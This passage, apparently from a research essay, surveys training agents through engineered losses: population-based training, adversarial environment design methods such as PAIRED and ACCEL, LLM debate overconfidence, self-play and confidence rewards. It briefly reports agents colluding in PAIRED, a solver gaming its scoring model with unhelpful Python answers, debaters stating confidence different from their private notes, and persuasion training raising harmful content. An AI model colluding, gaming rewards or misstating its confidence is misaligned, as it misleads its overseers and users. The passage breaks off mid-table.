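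The design also limited which rewards could evolve. Multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign, so the reward for tagging could shrink towards zero but could not become a penalty. Jaderberg and colleagues also acknowledge that population-based training is greedy, meaning it favours whatever works best at the moment. If a smaller reward for tagging led to better play only after, say, 50,000 matches of practice, agents with that reward could lose too often in the meantime and disappear from the population.

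### Selecting for something other than winning

The same training framework can evolve cooperative rewards if the designer changes the selection rule. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested this in two games where selfish play harms the group. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which grow only if some agents leave the field to clean a polluted water supply, for which they earn nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that quickly pick everything leave less for the whole group.

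Each agent received points for its own apples plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from the points all players had recently earned. Depending on its weights, the network could reward an agent when others did well or penalize it when it was far ahead of them. These weights evolved in a population of 50 agents.

When selection depended on each agent's own score and the system matched agents at random, the internal rewards tended to evolve selfishly. In Cleanup, the groups did no better than groups without internal rewards, which scored about zero in total. In Harvest, they did only moderately better.

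Two changes led to high scores in both games. The first grouped agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative, which raised scores only when rewards also evolved. The second gave all five players in a match the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total score. The system still selected the agents' policies by individual score, and it could match agents at random.

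Wang and colleagues changed the evolved rewards by varying who played together and whose score counted, without scheduling any defeats. A designer who wants agents less inclined to dominate might therefore get further by changing the selection criterion than by adding losses. But this isn't an option in a purely competitive game like Capture the Flag, where one team's win is the other's loss, so the two teams together have nothing to gain from restraint.

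### How the Capture the Flag agents fared against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in a tournament with and against the trained agents, on maps that neither had seen before. Two-person teams captured an average of 16 fewer flags per match than two-agent teams. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their chance of winning was about 5%.

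Another test gives some idea of how much the evolved rewards contributed. Pairs of agents collected flags on new maps with no opponents present:

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake III's points | 9 |
| Population with Quake III's points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

Replacing Quake III's points with evolved rewards raised the average from 14 to 23 flags. The evolved rewards also penalized agents when an opponent tagged them or captured a flag, which Quake III's points do not, so the gain may come partly from these extra signals rather than from evolution. The test also measures navigation and teamwork, not fighting.

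Jaderberg and colleagues then asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single complex map, the testers could win consistently by mapping the agents' preferred routes and coordinating attacks that avoided them. When the map changed every match, the testers found no reliable strategy, winning 25% of matches and drawing 6.3%. The agents still had exploitable habits, but an opponent could learn them only if the map stayed the same.

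The agents succeeded partly because they had faster reactions and better aim than people. In a later *Capture the Flag* experiment, DeepMind trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable to human reaction times (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). Strong human players won 21% of their matches against these agents, and the testers won 30%.

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags, so their advantage did not come from fighting more. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other people they had played with. Neither finding rules out a dominance drive, because the game offers no reward for giving way. But the larger reward for tagging probably did not make the agents fight at the expense of the flags.

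### Larger populations against a new adversary

The games testers could beat the agents on one map because they had hours to study opponents that no longer learned. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured how much training a new adversary needs to beat an agent that has stopped learning, and whether a larger population makes this harder. In earlier attempts to harden agents, extra training against one adversary protected an agent from that adversary, but a new one trained in the same way could still beat it.

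In their method, the agent to be protected trains against a group of *n* opponents. Each opponent first learns to beat the frozen agent, then the agent learns to beat all the frozen opponents, and the two stages repeat. The opponents have the same rewards and differ only in the random starting values of their networks. Because the rewards don't evolve, the experiment isolates the effect of meeting more opponents.

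Czempin and Gleave trained the agents for 25 million steps, froze them, and then trained new adversaries against them for up to 50 million steps. One of their two games was Laser Tag, in which players on a grid gain a point for tagging the opponent and lose one when tagged. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform agents trained by self-play. The average generally rose with populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, although the results were noisy. It almost doubled with 80 opponents, but later additions helped less than earlier ones.

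The computation required rose much faster than the protection. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so a population of *n* opponents required *n* + 1 times the computation of self-play. With 80 opponents, training took 81 times the computation for about twice the resistance. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation may still be worthwhile when an attacker has few resources or can practise against the agent only a limited number of times.

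The protection also weakened as adversaries kept training, and they eventually outperformed the population-trained agents on average. The adversaries' average results against the self-play agents worsened after 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the test. Czempin and Gleave suspect this is because training an adversary against self-play agents is less stable. Some self-play agents were hard to exploit from the start and others were easy, while the population-trained agents varied less.

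In the second game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor must infer it from the defender's movements. The standard attack failed in the original game but succeeded once the players could also send each other messages that had no effect on the score. The best response is to ignore such messages, but an adversary could use them to confuse an agent that had trained only by self-play.

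Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit. An adversary now had to train for at least as long as the agent to outperform it, and its advantage was small even after training twice as long. Czempin and Gleave think Simple Push needs fewer opponents because it allows only a few broad strategies, whereas players of Laser Tag can vary the details of their play much more. If they are right, the number of opponents an agent needs depends mainly on how many different strategies could defeat it, and a game like StarCraft would need a very large population.

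## Environments generated by an adversary

A designer can also make an agent lose without giving it an opponent, for example by putting a wall across a maze or pushing a walking robot. A second learning program, called an adversary, can choose the walls or pushes that cause the agent the most trouble.

Choosing training environments automatically is called unsupervised environment design. The designer lists the features that may vary, such as the positions of walls, and a program chooses a value for each, producing a level. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the framework in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* and compared three ways of choosing levels: at random, to minimise the agent's score, and to maximise its regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own.

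### Why a hostile adversary builds impossible levels

The most obvious adversary gets a higher reward the lower the agent scores. In a maze where the agent scores up to 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, the adversary can guarantee a 0 by walling off the goal, which is also simpler than designing a long, winding route that the agent sometimes fails to find. Dennis and colleagues found that this "minimax" adversary did build mazes with unreachable goals.

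The agent's policy learns nothing from such a maze. Every action leads to a score of 0, and the value function soon predicts 0, so no action turns out better or worse than expected.

An exploiter in StarCraft has to win under the same rules as the main agent, so the main agent usually could have done something differently. An adversary that controls the environment can leave the agent with no good response. In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The designers first limited these forces to a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

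Randomly generated levels rarely have walls that form anything like a maze, and they don't get harder as the agent improves.

### PAIRED: two agents and a level generator

The method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three programs together. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to improve. The antagonist is a second agent whose results help to show whether a level is solvable. The generator builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

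1. The generator places the starting point, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the level several times.
3. The system estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three then update their policies.

True regret would require the best possible policy for each level, which is rarely available, so the antagonist takes its place. The effect on the generator is easiest to see with three levels:

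| Level | Antagonist's best score | Protagonist's average score | PAIRED generator's reward | Minimax adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The minimax adversary does best with the impossible level, while PAIRED's generator does best with the hard but solvable one.

PAIRED also favours the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, if faster solutions get a higher reward. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and the protagonist fails two levels. If the antagonist solves one in 20% of the allowed steps and the other in 80%, the regret is 0.82 for the first and 0.28 for the second, so the generator starts with the first. Once the protagonist can solve it, the regret falls and the generator has to produce a harder level.

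This method depends on the antagonist's ability. If the antagonist can't solve a solvable level, the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for building that level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also reports that agents in PAIRED learned to collude, which would undermine a regret estimate based on comparing them.

### Caution under minimax and under regret

Minimax training can also teach too much caution. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two environments. Policy A earns 0 in both, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Minimax training favors A because its worst result is 0, compared with −1 for B. But B is much better when judged by largest regret, the most a policy falls short of the best available result, which is 1 point for B and 100 for A.

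If PAIRED's training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist together respond as well as possible, the protagonist's largest regret is provably as small as it can be. In tasks with a clear enough gap between success and failure, the protagonist will then succeed on every solvable level if some single policy can. Learning programs may never reach such an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't guarantee this result in any particular training run.

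Whether an adversary maximises the agent's regret or only minimises its score matters for a dominance drive. In the earlier example of a fight over a prize worth 4, with an injury scored as −10, the agent's regret is 4 if it yields to an opponent that is certain to lose and 10 if it fights one that is certain to win. An adversary that maximises regret could therefore exploit both needless retreat and needless aggression, while one that only minimises score would keep sending unbeatable opponents. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the mazes contain no rival to yield to.

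### Tests on unfamiliar mazes

To see whether the training carried over to new levels, Dennis and colleagues trained five agents per method from different random starting points and gave each agent ten attempts at every test maze. People had designed the hardest mazes, and none of the agents had trained on them.

| Training levels | Success in Labyrinth | Success in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
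| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Each figure covers only 50 attempts, so PAIRED's 18% is nine successes, and one good agent out of five could have produced all of them. Stronger evidence comes from the training, where only PAIRED kept generating solvable mazes with longer and longer routes. In the robot experiment, the agent trained with PAIRED performed better when mass and friction changed than the one trained by minimax.

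Agents trained on random levels have since done much better. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer implementations on eight mazes, including a Labyrinth. Agents trained on random levels solved the Labyrinth in 51% of attempts and averaged 76% across all eight mazes. Their score of 0% in 2020 therefore probably had a lot to do with the training set-up.

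### Replaying and editing hard levels

Training a generator is slow, so later methods mostly search for useful levels instead. Prioritized level replay (PLR) creates levels at random, scores each one by how much the agent might learn from it, and stores the highest-scoring ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PLR as replaying a stored level with a fixed probability and otherwise trying a new one.

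The original version had no robustness guarantee. The revised version only scores new levels, and the agent learns only from replayed ones. At equilibrium, the agent then minimises its largest regret, as in PAIRED, if the scores measure regret accurately.

A score also becomes less reliable as the agent changes. The formula in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) therefore combines two shares:

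replay probability = (1 − *ρ*) × share based on regret + *ρ* × share based on the score's age.

With *ρ* at 0.3, a level with 10% of the regret share and 30% of the age share has a 16% chance of selection.

Random search rarely finds good levels when there are many possible designs, especially once the agent is skilled. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small changes to levels that already have high regret scores, so a maze can become harder one wall at a time. *SPADE* (2026) notes that ACCEL needs a fraction of the computation of POET, an earlier method that maintains a whole population of agents and environments.

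*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) changed PAIRED to reward the generator and both agents for varied behaviour and to have agents imitate each other. These changes brought PAIRED's performance roughly level with that of the replay methods.

### When the scores favour mastered levels

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist to compare with the agent. They estimate regret from the agent's own record, often with a score called Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC):

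score = highest return the agent has ever had on the level − the agent's value estimate, averaged over the attempt.

This scoring method works only if the value function is accurate. Suppose an agent solves a level in 20% of attempts, and success earns a reward of 1. With an accurate estimate of 0.2, the level scores 0.8. If the agent overestimates its chances at 0.9, the level scores only 0.1. A level that it always solves but values at 0.7 would score 0.3, so the system would replay the mastered level more often than the one the agent usually fails. Overconfidence can therefore keep the defeats that might correct it out of training.

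*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that these scores were poor measures of how much an agent could still learn from a level. It tested them on a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings, using 2,500 levels spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC had no correlation with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and a slight correlation with how often the agent already solved it. A second common score, which averages the moments when the agent does better than predicted, was only weakly related to what the agent could learn.

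The stored levels were correspondingly easy, with agents averaging success rates of 84% to 97% in PLR and ACCEL. Rutherford and colleagues suspect poor value estimates, since the robot sees only part of its surroundings. Their analysis compares the scores with success rates but doesn't test the value estimates separately.

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), chooses levels without using the value function. It runs the agent on thousands of random levels, measures the success rate *p* on each, and keeps those with the highest *p*(1 − *p*). This formula, which AlphaStar's variance weighting also applies to opponents, favours levels the agent solves about half the time. The levels SFL selected had an average success rate of 59%.

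To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels and looked at those where each agent did worst. Agents trained with SFL did better on their worst levels than agents from PLR, ACCEL or random training did on theirs. In the single-robot task, however, all the methods performed similarly across the full set.

They also tested a score close to true regret, one minus the success rate, and allowed only solvable levels. It matched SFL, which suggests that the problem is the estimates of regret, not regret as a goal. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it gave the highest priority to levels the agent could never solve.

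### A better estimate of regret

Mead and colleagues kept regret as the goal but changed how it is estimated. They argue that hard levels usually produce disappointments, whereas the common scores depend on the agent doing well at some point. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), compares the highest value the agent predicts along its path with what follows. For example, the agent's estimate might rise to 0.7 when it sees the goal behind a door and fall to 0.1 when it can't get through. The drop of 0.6 suggests that a better policy could have done better on that level.

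But the estimate of 0.7 may have been too high, so an impossible level could receive a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

They tested the methods on ordinary mazes and on mazes where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. DEGen, their own generator, builds only the parts of a level that the agent sees as it explores.

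| Method | Ordinary mazes solved | Key mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% |

In key mazes, PLR did worse than random training when it used MaxMC as its score, but much better when it used MNA. DEGen's main advantage appeared when training levels grew from 13 to 21 squares a side. It then solved 80% of the key mazes, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, all with MNA. DEGen took about four times as long to train as either.

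The ranking changed again in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage squares. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. ACCEL did better with MaxMC than with MNA, and its MaxMC agents solved 16 of the 20 test puzzles at least some of the time, while SFL's agents solved only two. The best way to choose defeats evidently depends on the task, particularly on how common impossible and difficult levels are.

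### Solvable levels that still teach nothing

An adversary that measures regret perfectly can still select useless defeats. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its average reward is 0, while a policy given the goal's location would get 1. The agent's regret is therefore 1 and can't be reduced.

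If the other training levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, regret on them never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will then keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. Learnability has a similar flaw, because an agent that guesses at random succeeds in a T-maze half the time, which gives the T-maze the highest possible score of 0.25.

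Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, which trains an agent in stages. Once the agent reaches an equilibrium on the levels with the highest regret, ReMiDi fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that occur there, sets those levels aside and repeats the process with the rest. ReMiDi clearly outperformed standard regret training in environments with a lot of regret that no agent could remove.

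An engineered defeat can therefore improve a policy only if a better choice existed and the learner had enough information to make it. When an exploiter wins because the main agent couldn't have known what the exploiter was building, the defeat has the same limitation as a T-maze. Huang and colleagues' StarCraft agent improved against hidden strategies partly because it learned to scout.

### Newer scores and larger worlds

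Researchers still disagree about how to score levels. *TRACED* (2025) proposes another estimate of regret, *PACE* (2026) bases its score on changes in the agent's parameters, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability. SPADE describes CENIE, which combines regret with a preference for levels that lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. CENIE's designers found that the two work well together.

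The range of environments has also grown. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the approach to traffic scenarios and repeats the warning that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a zero-sum game. SPADE uses self-play in programs generated as training environments.

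Adaptive levels also make an agent's expectations harder to interpret. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the agent's results determine which levels come next, and that those levels affect its later results. The value function therefore learns from a changing selection of levels, which may differ greatly from those the agent meets afterwards.

### What an agent expects on an impossible level

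An impossible level can't improve the policy, but it can still correct the value function, which only has to learn that the agent will fail. Suppose an agent solves every solvable level, 30% of all levels are impossible, and the agent can't tell at the start which kind it faces. If it trains on the full mixture, it should learn to predict a 70% chance of success at the start of each level. If the designer removes the impossible levels from training, the agent will learn to predict a 100% chance, and it would be overconfident by 30 percentage points on the full mixture.

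*Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing* (2020) measured this kind of estimate directly. A generator learned to make game levels while an agent learned to play them, and the researchers recorded the value the agent assigned to each level from its first frame. Early in training, the agent correctly valued impossible levels at −1, but it began to value them more highly as the generator produced fewer of them. The researchers think the agent had probably forgotten them after millions of updates, although the later impossible levels may also have been more unusual.

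The result fits the idea that an agent needs continued experience of failure to keep its estimates accurate. The evidence is limited, however, because the game could not compile these levels, so they were broken rather than too hard. Their appearance may also have changed along with their frequency, so the experiment can't separate forgetting from unfamiliarity.

A designer could make impossible levels useful to the policy too by letting the agent give up. Suppose giving up scores 0 and a failed attempt scores −0.3. If the antagonist gives up on an impossible level and the protagonist persists, the regret is 0.3 instead of zero, so PAIRED's generator would gain by building such levels until the protagonist learned to give up. In the standard mazes, the agent could only move and turn, and persisting carried no penalty.

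## Language models that compete, debate and lose

Overconfidence is easier to measure in a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, than in a game-playing agent, because a language model can write out an estimate of its chances of winning.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models debated six policy questions. Each debater wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, it privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained the estimate. The two sides wrote at the same time, so neither had seen an opposing argument when it made its first estimate. By the last estimate, each side had read its opponent's first two speeches but not the third.

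They ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. The table shows the average estimates.

| Opponent | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with the odds given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| A copy, with both estimates made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

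### Why both debaters can't be right

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. Two debaters who each put their chances at 83.3% have claimed 166.6% between them. Since half of all debaters win, whoever the winners are, the average overconfidence at the end of the debates between different models was

83.3 − 50 = 33.3 percentage points.

This calculation doesn't depend on who won, which Prasad and Nguyen could not establish reliably. They used other language models as judges, and these often disagreed with each other or gave different verdicts on the same debate.

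A strong model may have good reason to start above 50%, but its weaker opponent should then start below 50%. In the debates between different models, even the least confident model gave an average opening estimate of 65%. The rise in the average estimate across both sides during the debate is also unjustified, because an argument that improves one side's chances reduces the other side's by the same amount.

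In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended by putting their own chance of winning above 75%. In a single debate, both sides could occasionally have good reason to expect a win, because neither has seen the other's final speech. Over many debates, however, cases in which both expect to lose should offset these.

Telling the models that the odds were even removed their initial overconfidence on average, though Gemini 2.0 Flash gave itself a 36% chance of winning and GPT-4o mini 57%. Average confidence later rose to 57.1%, a smaller rise than in the other set-ups, even though the models had been told the correct odds.

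Prasad and Nguyen also prompted the models to consider why their opponent might win. The models' estimates then rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, but still ended about 20 points too high. When the researchers told the models that their opponent, actually a copy of themselves, was a highly skilled debater, the estimates still started at about 64% and rose by 6.7 points.

A model's stated estimate may also differ from the one it uses in its reasoning. When the estimates were public and the model's private notes contained a number, the two numbers differed in 20% of cases. Some of the overconfidence may therefore be a debating tactic, although it was just as high when the estimates were private.

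These debates did not change the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The experiment therefore shows that opposition within a conversation did not make these models less confident, but it did not test whether training on lost debates would. The ten models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Self-play between opposed roles

Language models can train by self-play much as game-playing agents do. The language model is the policy, and an action is a complete reply. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. The prompt specified which role the model had.

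The reward came only at the end of a game: +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both after a draw. Because the same model played both sides, every game with a winner gave it both a win and a loss, so it could never win more than half of its games, however good it became.

Some roles are easier than others. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, so a win in that role says less about the quality of play. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracted it from the result. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, the training signals are:

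| Role | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | −1 − 0.4 = −1.4 |
| Second player | 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4 | −1 − (−0.4) = −0.6 |

A loss in the easier role leads to a larger correction, just as an unexpected loss does for an agent with a value function. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

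The running average estimates the chance of winning, but it is part of the training program, not the model. Training compares each result with that average rather than with anything the model has said about its chances. A model could therefore lose thousands of games, play better as a result and still be unable to say how likely it is to win.

Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether playing games would improve general reasoning. They used eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that did not appear in training. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score to only 39.7%. Self-play also did better than training against fixed opponents, which a model can learn to exploit.

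These scores count correct answers, so they don't measure calibration or dominance. Even the negotiation game had a zero-sum reward, so the model gained nothing from a deal that left both sides better off.

In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a word game with more sharply opposed roles. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it in conversation. The defender wins by announcing the word before saying it by accident. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and earlier replies receive a smaller share of that reward than later ones.

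The defender has to decide when it is sure enough to guess, so good calibration would help it win. But the reward depends only on the result, so a correct guess made with 55% confidence gets the same reward as one made with 95% confidence. Training can therefore teach the model when to guess without teaching it to state its confidence accurately.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on a cooperative game, in which a speaker helps a listener identify an object in as few turns as possible and both receive the same reward. The same model can thus learn from games where it should defeat the other player and games where it should help. This weakens the case that self-play must encourage a general habit of competing.

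### A challenger that sets harder tasks

Another form of self-play replaces the opponent in a game with a challenger that writes tasks for a solver. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for both roles. A separate model scored the solver's answers.

The solver writes several answers to each task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The challenger's reward is the negative of that average. Suppose four answers to a task score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The average is 4, so training makes the answer that scored 6 more likely and the one that scored 2 less likely. If answers to the challenger's tasks score 5 on average, this task was harder than usual, so training makes the challenger more likely to set similar ones.

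This challenger has the same aim as the minimax adversary that built unsolvable mazes, and it ran into a similar problem. Kuba and colleagues found that in some experiments the exchange eventually turned into nonsense. The solver learned to answer most questions in Python because the scoring model gave such answers high marks even when they were plainly unhelpful.

To remedy this, they added a second score for the quality of the whole exchange, including whether the task was clear and the answer useful. Both roles received this score, so the game was no longer zero-sum, and training could continue more or less indefinitely. In this case, making the learner lose was useful only once both roles were also rewarded for sensible tasks.

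Kuba and colleagues compared the trained models with the original on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The zero-sum version won 40.1% of comparisons, the version with the quality score 40.6%, and a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions 40.9%. These rates are improvements because many comparisons end in a tie, and the original model wins a third of the time against itself. The test doesn't measure whether a model knows when its answers are poor.

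Some systems try to set tasks of moderate difficulty instead. One is R-Zero, which Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *R-Diverse*. It rewards its challenger most when the solver gives its most common answer in half of its attempts. This resembles choosing mazes that an agent solves about half the time.

R-Zero has no answer key, however, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If six out of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer. The model then becomes more consistent, and perhaps more confident, though nothing in training can show that it is wrong. A failed attempt means only that the answer differed from the model's most common one, which is a poor basis for correcting overconfidence.

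R-Zero's gains usually level off or reverse after about three rounds. *R-Diverse* attributes this to the challenger repeatedly posing problems that look different but require the same skills. Its remedy is to record earlier problems and penalise new ones with similar solutions. With this change, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for five rounds and reached an average of 52.6% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero and 42.6% before training. Again, the comparison covers only accuracy.

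Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) saw diminishing returns too, in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. They trained a mathematics model on its own answers, and its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds added little or lowered it. They also found that most research on self-play concentrates on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Debates and negotiations have no such answers, which makes it harder to give a model a reliable signal that it has lost.

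### Rewarding honest confidence

A more direct way to reduce overconfidence is to make the reward depend on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer a question and then state its confidence, *q*, as a number from 0 to 1. The reward was

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to measure the error in a probability.

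Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is correct and −*q*² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model still earns more by choosing answers that are more likely to be correct.

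An ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has an expected value of *p*, whatever confidence the model states. The table compares the two for an answer with an even chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Expected reward without the confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 83% | 0.97 | −0.69 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
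| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The same calculation would apply to a debate, with *c* equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The squared-error penalty for a loss would be 0.81 if the model had put its chances at 90%, but 0.01 if it had put them at 10%. A win-or-lose reward is the same in both cases, so it gives the model no incentive to estimate its chances honestly.

Both parts of Damani and colleagues' reward are necessary. With only the squared error, a model could earn the highest possible reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. They could have used the logarithmic score instead of the squared error, since it also favours honest probabilities, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Under that score, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better by giving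 a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

### What the confidence reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so lower is better.

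| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training's apparent improvement in calibration on HotpotQA probably came from the model answering more questions correctly while remaining almost certain about all of them. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and gets 63% of them right has a calibration error of 0.37, the same as the error in the table. The other tests show the same pattern, with an accuracy of 53.9% and an error of 0.46. The model's confidence also didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones any better than chance.

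This result resembles the case of the hypothetical agent that trained against exploiters for a month and won more often but was just as overconfident. Ordinary training had penalised the model for wrong answers but had never scored its confidence.

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. Separate training on mathematics problems reduced the error on those problems to 0.10, compared with 0.26 after ordinary training. The improvement was smaller on the six unfamiliar tests, where the model trained on HotpotQA still had an error of 0.21. Its confidence in different answers to the same question also sometimes added up to more than 100%, like the estimates of the two debaters.

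Changing the instructions helped much less than changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

They also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, nearly as low as with the confidence reward. Records of past failures can therefore correct an estimate without changing how the original model answers questions. But the system needs two large models instead of one.

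*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and squared error but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

These experiments involved answering questions. In a contest, someone would also have to judge the result reliably, which Prasad and Nguyen could not do for their debates. Accurate confidence also doesn't guarantee restraint. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its answer, so the estimate could not affect that answer. A model trained this way might correctly estimate its chance of winning at 30% and compete anyway, unless the reward also made yielding worthwhile.

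### Training to win over an audience

Competition can also teach a model harmful ways of winning. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models had to base each message on a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and were instructed to stay truthful.

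For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o mini played these people, each with a different personality. The simplest method trained the model to imitate the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the simulated people had said about both versions.

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. After training with text feedback, Qwen's messages beat the original model's in 50.5% of sales comparisons, 53.0% of election comparisons and 57.5% of social media comparisons. The figures for Llama were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after this training.

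| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
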